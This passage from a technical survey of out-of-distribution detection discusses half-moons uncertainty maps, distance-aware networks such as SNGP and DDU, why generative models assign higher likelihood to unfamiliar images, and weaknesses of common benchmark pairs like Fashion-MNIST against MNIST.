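Other groups have since repeated the CIFAR-10 test with different networks. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.937 for DUQ, 0.944 for a single ordinary network and 0.977 for a five-network ensemble. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.843 for DUQ and 0.937 for an ensemble. Tuning in the second paper set DUQ's penalty to zero, so its DUQ result is best compared with the 0.861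 in the table.

### Should a detector flag (1, 1000)?

Half-moons inputs have only two coordinates, and both help determine the class. Most real inputs also contain information that is irrelevant to the label. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with another two-dimensional problem, in which each coordinate is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, apart from occasional random errors, so the best classifier ignores the second.

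Suppose the classifier receives the input (1, 1000). The second coordinate is 1,000 standard deviations from its mean, so the input almost certainly comes from another distribution. The classifier treats it exactly like (1, 0) and predicts the positive class.

If the coordinates are medical measurements, such an extreme value could mean a rare condition or a broken instrument, and a doctor would want to know. But van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that the second coordinate could instead be the temperature on the surface of a distant planet, in which case the classifier should ignore it. The training data could be identical in both cases, so a detector cannot learn from the data which case applies. Someone has to specify which factors matter, as Ahmed and Courville argue for images.

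A network trained only for accuracy can ignore the second coordinate and give (1, 1000) and (1, 0) the same features. Forcing the network to respond to that coordinate makes detection possible but can make classification harder. On CIFAR-10, DUQ's penalty reduced accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%.

Even when every coordinate matters, distance depends on the units. On the half-moons plane, the point (0, 2) is 1 unit from the centre line of the nearest crescent, and (3.5, 0.5) is 1.5 units away. If we double the vertical scale, the first distance becomes 2 and the second stays 1.5, so the first point is now further from the data, although the classes are as easy to separate as before. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would remove the dependence on units, but it would also give the planet's temperature as much weight as any other measurement.

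### Judging a map by eye

The standard half-moons dataset has no OOD examples, so AUROC can't be computed on it. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) gets around this by estimating the density of the training points across the plane and using the estimate to label regions as ID or OOD. This in effect defines OOD as low density, which is one of many possible alternatives to the training distribution.

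Researchers can interpret the same pattern in opposite ways because there is no agreed answer. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports high uncertainty near the class boundary and low uncertainty further away, and treats this as a success. Van Amersfoort and colleagues count the same pattern as a failure of ensembles. Both readings are reasonable, because a score for ambiguous inputs should be high at the boundary and a score for unfamiliar inputs should be high away from the data.

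Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich also used half-moons to test whether a network's uncertainty rises with noise. They gave each network the noise level of its input. The ensemble's uncertainty changed significantly and DUQ's did not, so the ensemble did better on this test.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues' version of the test has too little noise to reveal another weakness of DUQ. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous input may fall between two centroids and be far from both, which makes it look like an unfamiliar one. With low noise, the crescents overlap so little that hardly any training points are ambiguous.

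The map's appearance also depends on settings the researcher chooses. Van Amersfoort and colleagues needed a small length scale, between 0.05 and 0.5, to get a good map, although the length scale did not affect accuracy. If an input's features are at a root-mean-square distance of 0.3 from a centroid, DUQ's confidence is 0.61 with their length scale of 0.3, but would be 0.96 with a length scale of 1. They also scaled the colours within the figure, so a colour shows relative confidence, not whether a point would pass a particular threshold.

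On images, the length scale was chosen by validation accuracy because there is no complete map to inspect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (2026) still draws half-moons maps, on a grid with 100 values per coordinate, or 10,000 points. A grid with 100 values per pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image would have 10^1568 points, far too many to check.

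### Distance-aware networks

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) turns the desired map into a general requirement that models be distance-aware. A model is distance-aware if its uncertainty rises with an input's distance from the training data, measured by a "suitable metric". An ordinary classifier fails this requirement because its confidence depends on the input's distance from the class boundary.

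Their method, SNGP, replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on distance in feature space. It also constrains the earlier layers, h, so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

$$L_1\|x_1-x_2\|\le\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|\le L_2\|x_1-x_2\|$$

The lower bound prevents feature collapse, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features. SNGP uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes at most α times as fast as the input, with α below 1, a network with B blocks satisfies the condition with L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B. SNGP keeps α small by rescaling the weights during training, a technique called spectral normalisation.

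The guarantee is loose for deep networks. With 11 blocks and α = 0.5, the network may shrink a distance by a factor of 2,048 or stretch it by a factor of 86. But SNGP's half-moons map looked much like that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the plane. When Liu, Lin and colleagues used the new final layer without spectral normalisation, uncertainty still largely followed the class boundary.

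SNGP also did well on images. With CIFAR-10 as ID, it reached an AUPR of 0.990 against SVHN and 0.905 against CIFAR-100, compared with 0.964 and 0.888 for a ten-network ensemble. DUQ scored 0.973 and 0.854, which is better than the ensemble on SVHN but worse on CIFAR-100.

Mukhoti and colleagues proposed a simpler method, DDU. It trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and uses the density as its score. DDU produced the desired half-moons map, but the same score failed on a network without residual connections.

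The image results matched the map in this case. With CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, DDU on a residual network had an AUROC of 0.979, about the same as a five-network ensemble's 0.977. On VGG-16, which has no residual connections, the density score reached only 0.896 even with spectral normalisation, while an ensemble reached 0.928. This is some of the best evidence that a half-moons map can show a property that matters for images.

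A good map on the half-moons test does not guarantee good detection on harder data. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU with ImageNet as ID and ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult set of images from other classes, as OOD. With a ResNet-50, DDU's AUROC was 0.594, and none of the other methods they tried on that network did better.

Distance awareness depends on a metric that captures relevant differences, which is much harder to find for images than for points in a plane. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that their constraint usually makes distances between features meaningful, even if distances between pixels are not. But Postels and colleagues found that stronger constraints did not reliably improve OOD detection, and suggest that the ordinary straight-line distance behind these constraints is not meaningful for images. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*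 (2023) found that such constraints can help detection on simple tasks, including CIFAR-10, but make no significant difference on more complex ones. The constraints also made the networks generalise less well to OOD data.

The half-moons test has only two classes, so it cannot show that DUQ has trouble with large numbers of classes. Postels et al. and Mukhoti et al. both failed to get DUQ to converge on CIFAR-100. Postels et al. attribute this to the centroids, which become noisy with 100 classes and few examples of each.

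A score that gives a good map of the half-moons may still be poor at catching classification errors. When Postels and colleagues tested networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, DDU separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of only 0.673, compared with 0.782 for the softmax entropy of an ordinary network and 0.850 for an ensemble.

### What a bad map can reveal

The test is still useful for finding faults, because it takes little compute and failures are easy to see. If a method is supposed to be uncertain away from its training data, one confident area in an empty part of the plane shows that it does not have this property in general. Failing the test does not mean that the method will do badly on images, as the ensemble results show.

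Khanna, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-layer Radial Basis Function Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection*, used a four-class version of the test to diagnose a fault in their own design. Their network has several layers of centroids, and inputs far from all the centroids in a layer produce an output close to zero. Training produced a shortcut in which centroids were placed near three of the classes and a zero output represented the fourth. The network classified the training data accurately but also assigned distant points to the fourth class with high confidence.

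On the map, the colour of that class spread across the empty plane. Khanna and colleagues then changed the network so that an input mapped to zero in one layer could not regain high confidence in a later one, and the confident areas shrank to the crescents. A low AUROC on a pair of image datasets could also have revealed a problem, but not that the network was assigning everything unfamiliar to the same class.

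## Why can a model find unfamiliar images more likely than its own training data?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training inputs, usually to produce new ones. Some of these models can also calculate a probability or density for any input, called the input's likelihood. They seem well suited to OOD detection because they model P(X) itself, and Bishop had proposed rejecting low-density inputs in 1994. In 2018, however, several groups found that deep generative models often give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than the images they trained on.

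### The 2018 experiments

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a model that calculates exact densities, on Fashion-MNIST and then used it to score MNIST digits. They did the same with CIFAR-10 and the house numbers in SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension,

$$\text{BPD}(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{D}$$

where D is the number of values in an image. This is 784 for Fashion-MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

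| Images scored | Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the same dataset | 2.958 | 3.464 |
| MNIST or SVHN | 1.833 | 2.389 |
| An image of one uniform shade | 0.339 | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 8.686 | 15.773 |

The gap between clothes and digits is 1.125 bits per dimension, or about 880 bits per image, so a typical digit has a density about 2^880 times that of a typical clothing image. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image.

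The effect disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN assigns a lower likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers, and one trained on MNIST assigns a lower likelihood to images of clothes than to digits.

Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations. Nearly the whole range of scores had shifted, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, behaved the same way. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN scored higher throughout training.

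These results gave the two dataset pairs their reputation for difficulty. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, 2021), a PixelCNN's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.074 for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST and 0.113 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, far worse than guessing. But the pairs are hard only for likelihood. Ordinary classifiers do much better on both, and simple rules can separate clothes from digits. Flagging the *most* likely images instead would raise the first AUROC to 0.926, but such a detector would accept random noise.

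### A narrower distribution around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result with an approximation. Write p* for the training distribution, q for the OOD distribution and p for the model's density, and suppose that p* and q have the same mean. Expanding log p around that mean to second order gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{H\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\big\}$$

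where H contains the second derivatives of log p at the mean, Σ is a covariance matrix, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Near a peak the second derivatives are negative, so an OOD distribution with less variance than the training data gets a higher average log density. For the tightly bunched OOD points in Zhang and Wischik's example, the formula gives (1 − 0.01)/2 = 0.495, which is exactly right.

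To apply the formula to images, they needed to simplify Glow. Glow is a normalizing flow, which uses an invertible function f to turn an image into equally many numbers that should follow a standard Gaussian. Its log density has two parts:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first part is the Gaussian log density of the transformed image. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. For SVHN, the first part was slightly lower than for CIFAR-10 but the volume term was much higher, so the volume term seemed the likely cause. But when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, SVHN still had the higher likelihood.

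For this version, the approximation puts SVHN ahead of CIFAR-10 by

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right)$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all pixel positions. The α's depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN has the higher likelihood whatever the network learns. Swapping the two datasets reverses the sign, which is consistent with the effect occurring in only one direction. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The explanation also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey raises an image's likelihood, and their experiments confirmed this.

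The approximation is crude because it is accurate only near the mean, and few photographs resemble the average of all photographs. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, point out that the approximation amounts to treating the whole model as a single Gaussian. Fashion-MNIST consists of separate clusters, such as trousers and sneakers, and a flow that must map them all onto one Gaussian may give high density to the empty space between them.

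Kamoi and Kobayashi tested this by training Glow on only trousers and sneakers, first with the usual single Gaussian and then with a separate Gaussian-like component for each class. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, so the digits became much less likely. However, a single-Gaussian Glow trained only on trousers, and so on just one cluster, still gave the digits a far higher likelihood than the two-component model did, with a negative log-likelihood of 1,792. Mismatched clusters are therefore only part of the explanation. The method also requires sorting the training images into clusters in advance, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets of each dataset because the full ones would have required many clusters.

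### Where a high-dimensional Gaussian keeps its probability

High density does not guarantee that an input is likely to occur. Take a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a Fashion-MNIST image. Its log density is

$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{784}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

which is highest at the origin. But the squared distance of a draw from the origin is a sum of 784 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. Almost all draws therefore lie near distance √784 = 28, with about 95% of them between 26.6 and 29.4. At distance 28 the log density is 392 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower than at the origin.

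Samples almost never land near the origin because there is so little volume there. The density is about 10^128 times lower at distance 28 from the origin than at distance 14, but a thin shell at 28 has about 10^236 times the volume of an equally thin shell at 14.

The inputs whose log density is close to the average form what information theorists call the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up led by Nalisnick, proposes accepting an input only if it belongs to the model's typical set. For a single input, the condition is

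$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\varepsilon$$

where H, the entropy, is the average of −log p(x), and ε sets how much deviation to allow. With a suitable ε, the Fashion-MNIST Glow would then reject the all-black image for being too likely and random noise for not being likely enough.

Glow's high likelihoods for house numbers may therefore be correct. These images might lie in a region where CIFAR-10's true density is high but which is so small that samples from the distribution practically never fall in it. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) similarly argues that a failed likelihood test need not mean that the generative model is bad.

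The typicality test, though, still uses only the density to detect OOD data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) note in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the test cannot detect OOD data whose likelihoods are distributed like those of the ID data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* itself reports that results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

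Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on the feature one measures. In the Gaussian example, the origin is highly unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of the 784 coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all draws. The point (1, 1, …, 1) passes the typicality test because its distance from the centre is exactly 28, but its average coordinate is 28 standard deviations from zero.

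### What the models learn about pixels

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, both in photographs of clothes and in drawings of digits. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that normalizing flows mostly learn local patterns like this one, and very little about what an image shows.

They studied RealNVP, a flow built from the same kind of layer as Glow. Each layer leaves some of the pixels alone and uses them to transform the rest:

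$$y=(x+t)\,e^{s}$$

Here x is a pixel to be transformed, and a small network computes t and s from the pixels the layer leaves unchanged. The layer adds the sum of the s values to the log-likelihood, so training favours a large s. But a large s also magnifies x + t. This makes the result less likely under the Gaussian, so the likelihood is high only when −t is a close prediction of x.

In many layers the two sets of pixels alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the network can predict each pixel from its immediate neighbours. A network trained on pictures of clothes can do this just as well for digits. It only needs to learn that a pixel surrounded by black is probably black, because most of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black.

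Kirichenko and colleagues then made the task harder by having each layer predict one half of the image from the other. A flow trained only on images of clothes still reproduced the missing half of an MNIST digit almost perfectly. It could do this without having learned anything about digits because the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

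Lack of capacity doesn't explain this failure, since flows could separate two datasets when Kirichenko and colleagues explicitly trained them to. Detection even improved when the researchers reduced the capacity of the small networks inside each layer, and when they trained flows on high-level features from another network instead of on pixels.

Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh measured how much of the likelihood comes from local regularities. They compared a full PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, with a local version that used only pixels up to three rows or columns away. The table gives bits per dimension.

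| Trained on | Tested on | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Using the whole image improves the model's score on clothes by only 0.11 bits per dimension, or about 86 of roughly 2,200 bits per image, and doesn't improve its score on digits. The full model has therefore learned something specific to clothes, but this makes up about 4% of the score, and the digits' greater smoothness has a much larger effect.

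### Likelihood ratios and complexity corrections

If local regularities outweigh the useful part of the likelihood, one remedy is to estimate their contribution separately and remove it. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh do this by dividing the full model's likelihood by the local model's. Using the averages in the table above, the log of this ratio is 86 bits for clothes and about −8 bits for digits. Two earlier methods also use a likelihood ratio, but with a different denominator.

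In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), Ren, Liu and colleagues argue that background statistics dominate the likelihood. They treat an image as having two independent parts, the background and the meaningful content. They estimate the background's likelihood with a second model trained on randomly altered images. The alterations should destroy the meaning and leave the background statistics intact. The score is the ratio of the first model's likelihood to the second's. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh object that not every image divides neatly into background and content, and that there is no principled reason to choose one kind of random change over another.

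*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that simpler images get higher likelihoods. A model's −log₂ p(x) is roughly the number of bits that an ideal compressor based on the model would need to store x. The paper compares this number with the size of the file produced by an ordinary image compressor, such as FLIF. FLIF needs 4.19 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.93 for SVHN. The Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 needs 3.464 and 2.389, which is 0.73 fewer bits than FLIF for the CIFAR-10 photographs but only 0.54 fewer for the SVHN house numbers. Ranking the images by this difference correctly makes the photographs more familiar.

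Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh collected these AUROCs, mostly from the original papers, so the underlying networks differ:

| Score | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN likelihood | 0.074 | 0.113 | 0.602 |
| Ratio to a background model | 0.997 | 0.912 | not reported |
| Glow corrected with FLIF | 0.998 | 0.950 | 0.736 |
| PixelCNN corrected with FLIF | 0.967 | 0.929 | 0.535 |
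| Ratio of full to local PixelCNN | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.949 |

All the repairs work well on the two dataset pairs that made the problem famous. CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, is a more revealing test because its images are not simpler than CIFAR-10's, and FLIF needs 4.44 bits per dimension to compress the CelebA images. The PixelCNN's uncorrected likelihood already separated the two datasets slightly better than chance, and correcting it with FLIF reduced performance to close to chance. Correcting for complexity makes sense if complexity is misleading, but here it was part of the evidence that the faces were out-of-distribution.

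Each denominator amounts to a guess about what OOD images look like, and by the Neyman–Pearson argument, the ratio is the best possible test only if that guess is right. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) reports that methods trained on perturbed copies of the inputs fail for certain OOD datasets. Another fix uses the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion, computed from an ensemble of generative models. It reached 1.000 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.766 on clothes against digits.

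### Is the model wrong, or the criterion?

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that no single score works against every OOD distribution, attribute the problem to errors in the models. They think it reasonable to assume that nobody would ever draw a house number from CIFAR-10's distribution, or a digit from Fashion-MNIST's, even with infinitely many samples. The true density of such images is then zero, and a perfect model would detect all of them by density alone. They object to the typical-set explanation because it requires that CIFAR-10's distribution could occasionally produce house numbers, in which case no detector could be perfect. In their view, methods inspired by typical sets may succeed because they happen to correct for the model's errors.

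Even a tiny error in a model can make unfamiliar images more likely than its training data. Suppose a model describes clothes as well as Glow does but, with a tiny probability ε, produces a digit as realistic as those from a Glow trained on MNIST. The MNIST-trained Glow scored 1.262 bits per dimension on digits, or 989 bits per image. A digit therefore takes 989 + log₂(1/ε) bits to encode under the combined model, compared with about 2,319 for a clothing image. The digits are more likely unless ε is below about 10^−400. Nobody would notice such an error in the model's samples or in its likelihood on new clothes. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a model can generate good images, score well on held-out data and still fail at OOD detection.

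But the calculation is also a reason not to use density to detect unfamiliar images. If only one in 10^100 images drawn from the real distribution of clothing images were a digit, even a perfect model would assign digits a higher density than clothes. Detection by density works only if the unwanted images are impossible under the real distribution, or so improbable that no training set could confirm how rare they are.

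In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue that the problem lies in using density as the criterion. They propose that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not depend on how we represent the same information. Density violates this principle, as the change from x to e^x showed, because it falls where new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they push points together.

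A point's probability density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. In a standard normal distribution, for example, the density at 3 is about a ninetieth of the density at 0. If we replace each value with its percentile, written as a fraction, 3 becomes 0.9987 and 0 becomes 0.5, and every point between 0 and 1 has a density of exactly 1. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test can then distinguish any of these points, although no information has been lost. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can rank the points by density in any order, and conclude that a detector needs explicit prior knowledge about what makes an input anomalous.

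The argument about the choice of coordinates applies to continuous inputs. PixelCNN instead assigns probabilities to a finite set of digital images, and relabelling the images doesn't change those probabilities. Since PixelCNN also assigns higher probabilities to house numbers than to photographs, the choice of coordinates can't be the whole explanation.

Li and colleagues make a similar point with an example that involves no change of coordinates. The ID data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, a perfect model of breed frequencies assigns each dog breed one hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. This difference doesn't help to detect other animals. A model with only two categories, "dog" and "cat", would work better, but choosing those categories requires knowing which differences matter.

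Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP models of different sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The models with the worst likelihood on new faces were poor detectors, but detection also got worse once the likelihood improved past a certain point. If model error causes these failures, the usual way of reducing it, raising the likelihood of held-out data, does not reliably remove the part of the error responsible.

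Zhang and colleagues are probably right that the models' density estimates are wrong for house numbers and photographs. But density may still be a poor score for the models people can build, because errors far too small to affect anything else can reverse its ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Diffusion models

The 2018 figures are for a small version of Glow, and image generation has since moved to other designs, such as diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Its training loss measures how well it removes the noise and is related to a bound on the likelihood, so researchers can use it as a detection score.

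Li and colleagues scored images by how accurately the Diffusion Transformer, a 2023 model trained on ImageNet, could restore them after noise was added. The score worked fairly well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but, in their words, failed "catastrophically" on photographs of textures. The model could often restore a noisy texture accurately even though it hadn't trained on that dataset. They see this as the same failure that Kirichenko and colleagues found in normalizing flows, where skill at reproducing low-level detail carries over to images with unfamiliar content.

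Detectors from 2023 and 2024 mostly use diffusion models in other ways. They measure how much an image changes when the model adds and then removes noise, how well the model fills in a missing part, or how the image changes over the denoising steps. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* combines several such measurements in a method called DISC. DISC compares the noisy image with the model's cleaned-up version at many noise levels, using pixel error, similarity of structure and appearance, and texture and frequency content. A standard anomaly detector fitted to ID images then turns the list of results into a score.

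With ImageNet as ID, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.740 over five OOD sets, and the best classifier-based score had 0.653. With CIFAR-10 as ID, DISC reached 0.826, slightly below the 0.842 of the Mahalanobis distance. These averages are hard to interpret because they mix different kinds of shift. The CIFAR-10 tests include MNIST digits and butterflies, but also CIFAR-10 photographs that have been partly blacked out or mirrored, and a mirrored photograph still belongs to a known class.

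DISC is mainly meant to tell types of shift apart. On ImageNet, a small network trained on labelled examples of each type identified the right one 62% of the time using DISC's measurements, and 34% of the time using the scores of all the ordinary detectors together. On CIFAR-10, both gave about 71%. To decide only whether an image is ID or OOD, DISC still reduces its measurements to a single number, so Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem applies to it too. It also needs more computation than an ordinary detector, because it denoises each image at many noise levels.

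## Why is Fashion-MNIST against MNIST a weak test?

Many methods other than deep generative models separate Fashion-MNIST from MNIST well, some using almost no information about clothing. The pair is known as difficult because those models often assign higher likelihoods to the digits than to the clothes.

### A flat boundary between clothes and digits

Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, looked for a linear rule that separates the two datasets. Such a rule gives each of the 784 pixels a weight w_i, adds up the weighted pixel values x_i, and compares the sum with a cut-off β. It separates the datasets perfectly if

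$$\sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i>\beta$$

for every image of clothing and the sum is below β for every digit. They found a rule that does this. The number of pixels alone can't explain the result, because the datasets contain 140,000 images between them. If someone labelled images at random, a linear rule with 784 weights could typically separate only about 1,600 of them.

CIFAR-10 and SVHN are slightly harder to separate. The best linear rule that Just and Ghosal found correctly classified about 82% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 85% of the SVHN house numbers. They then summarised each image by its first 30 principal components, the directions in which the images vary most, and trained a network with only three hidden units and about 100 adjustable weights. It correctly classified 95.6% of the photographs and 99.1% of the house numbers.

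These rules are not OOD detectors, because they learned from examples of both datasets, and a real detector has no digits to train on. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019) trained large networks to separate one dataset from another, which the networks did almost perfectly. When they replaced the OOD dataset with one that the networks had never seen, average accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 50% for guessing.

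### A Gaussian fitted to pixels

Just and Ghosal's second experiment avoids this objection. They fitted a single multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of the Fashion-MNIST training images, without using the labels or any digits, and ranked new images by their density under that Gaussian. The AUROC against MNIST was 0.865, and a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 in the same way reached 1.0 against SVHN.

The five-network ensemble that van Amersfoort and colleagues tested on clothes against digits scored 0.861. The Gaussian scored 0.004 higher, but the two experiments had different set-ups, so this does not mean that it is better. The ensemble's convolutional networks were trained to classify types of clothing, and each image was scored by the entropy of their average prediction. The Gaussian has no representation of a shirt or a shoe, so a score of about 0.86 on this pair is not evidence that a method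 has learned what clothes look like.

A restricted version of the Gaussian did better still. It models the 100 main directions of variation separately and assumes equal variance in all the others. Its AUROC on clothes against digits was 0.958, about the same as DUQ's 0.955. But the number of directions has to be chosen, and Just and Ghosal used 2,500 for CIFAR-10. If they picked 100 by looking at results on digits, 0.958 would overstate the method's performance.

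These results may seem to conflict with Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Just and Ghosal object that this explanation is based on the variance of each pixel separately and leaves out how pixels vary together. A ball in the hole of a ring has the same centre as the ring and less variance in every direction, but does not overlap it.

An example with two neighbouring pixels shows why a Gaussian can detect such a difference. Suppose that in the training data each pixel has variance 1 and the correlation between them is 0.95. In the OOD data, each pixel has the same mean as in training but half the variance, and the two are uncorrelated. A Gaussian that ignores the correlation gives the OOD data an average log density 0.5 higher than the training data. But the difference between the two pixels varies little in training, and OOD images often have differences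 that would be extreme there. A Gaussian that includes the correlation therefore gives the OOD data an average log density 4.1 lower than the training data.

Something like this must happen on a much larger scale with the house numbers. Their average log density under the CIFAR-10 Gaussian was about −199,300, compared with 5,060 for new photographs. This gap means their squared distance from the mean, measured relative to the variation in the training data, is more than 100 times that of a typical photograph. Each pixel varies less in the house numbers than in CIFAR-10, so the excess must come from combinations of pixel values that barely vary among the photographs. In natural images these are usually fine-grained differences between neighbouring pixels, which reveal little about what the picture shows.

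### What gives the digits away

Brightness alone separates many MNIST images from Fashion-MNIST images. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the average pixel is about 0.13 in MNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST, because thin pen strokes leave most of the frame black while a coat fills much of it. But some clothes also leave a lot of black background. Ren and colleagues report in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the images with the highest likelihood are mostly sandals in Fashion-MNIST and mostly 1s with a large proportion of black pixels in MNIST.

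The datasets also differ in how their images fill the frame. Each MNIST digit fits in a box of 20 by 20 pixels centred in a 28 by 28 frame, so the outermost pixels are almost always black. For Fashion-MNIST, Xiao and colleagues trimmed each photograph of clothing and shrank it until its longer side measured 28 pixels, so nearly every garment touches two edges of the frame. A rule that only checks for non-black pixels at the edge should therefore separate the datasets very well.

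A digit's shape can also affect its likelihood. In one of Just and Ghosal's models, the digit 1 had a clearly higher likelihood than the other digits, which they attribute to its resemblance to trousers. This is a reasonable mistake for a detector to make, but a single AUROC for all ten digits doesn't show it.

Ahmed and Courville warn that the same problem affects tests on colour photographs. Datasets differ in how people collected and processed their images, and a detector may be picking up only these differences. To show this, they fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood as a detection score. The table gives the average precision, a standard estimate of AUPR, on five common OOD sets. TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects, and LSUN and iSUN contain scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. A random score would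 get about 50%.

| OOD images | Average precision |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.0% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.8% |
| iSUN, shrunk | 99.2% |

This result was comparable to those of much more elaborate methods on every set except the cropped LSUN images. Most of those crops are patches of fairly uniform colour and texture, so a measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%. The Gaussian mixture scored 58.1% on the cropped LSUN images and 99.8% on the shrunk ones, although both sets come from the same collection of scenes.

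Another problem with the TinyImageNet result, as Ahmed and Courville point out, is that TinyImageNet includes dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also classes in CIFAR-10. If the task is to find new classes, a detector should accept those images. But it has to reject them to get a near-perfect score, so the test rewards detectors for recognising which dataset an image comes from rather than what object it shows.

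### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend testing with images from a single dataset. For CIFAR-10, they train a classifier on nine classes, treat the tenth as OOD, and repeat this for each class. The known and unknown images then share a camera style, resolution and method of preparation, so these features are much less useful for telling them apart.

The Gaussian mixture that scored above 99% on shrunken scenes averaged 11.2% on this test. Scoring the images at random would give about 10%, because the held-out class makes up a tenth of the test images.

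Trained classifiers did better, but by less than their results on dataset pairs would suggest. The MSP had an average precision of 34.9%, even though the classifiers labelled 96% of images from the known classes correctly. Average precision also depended heavily on the held-out class. It was 49.1% for deer but only 14.1% for automobiles, probably because trucks were still among the known classes and a network can confidently label a car as a truck.

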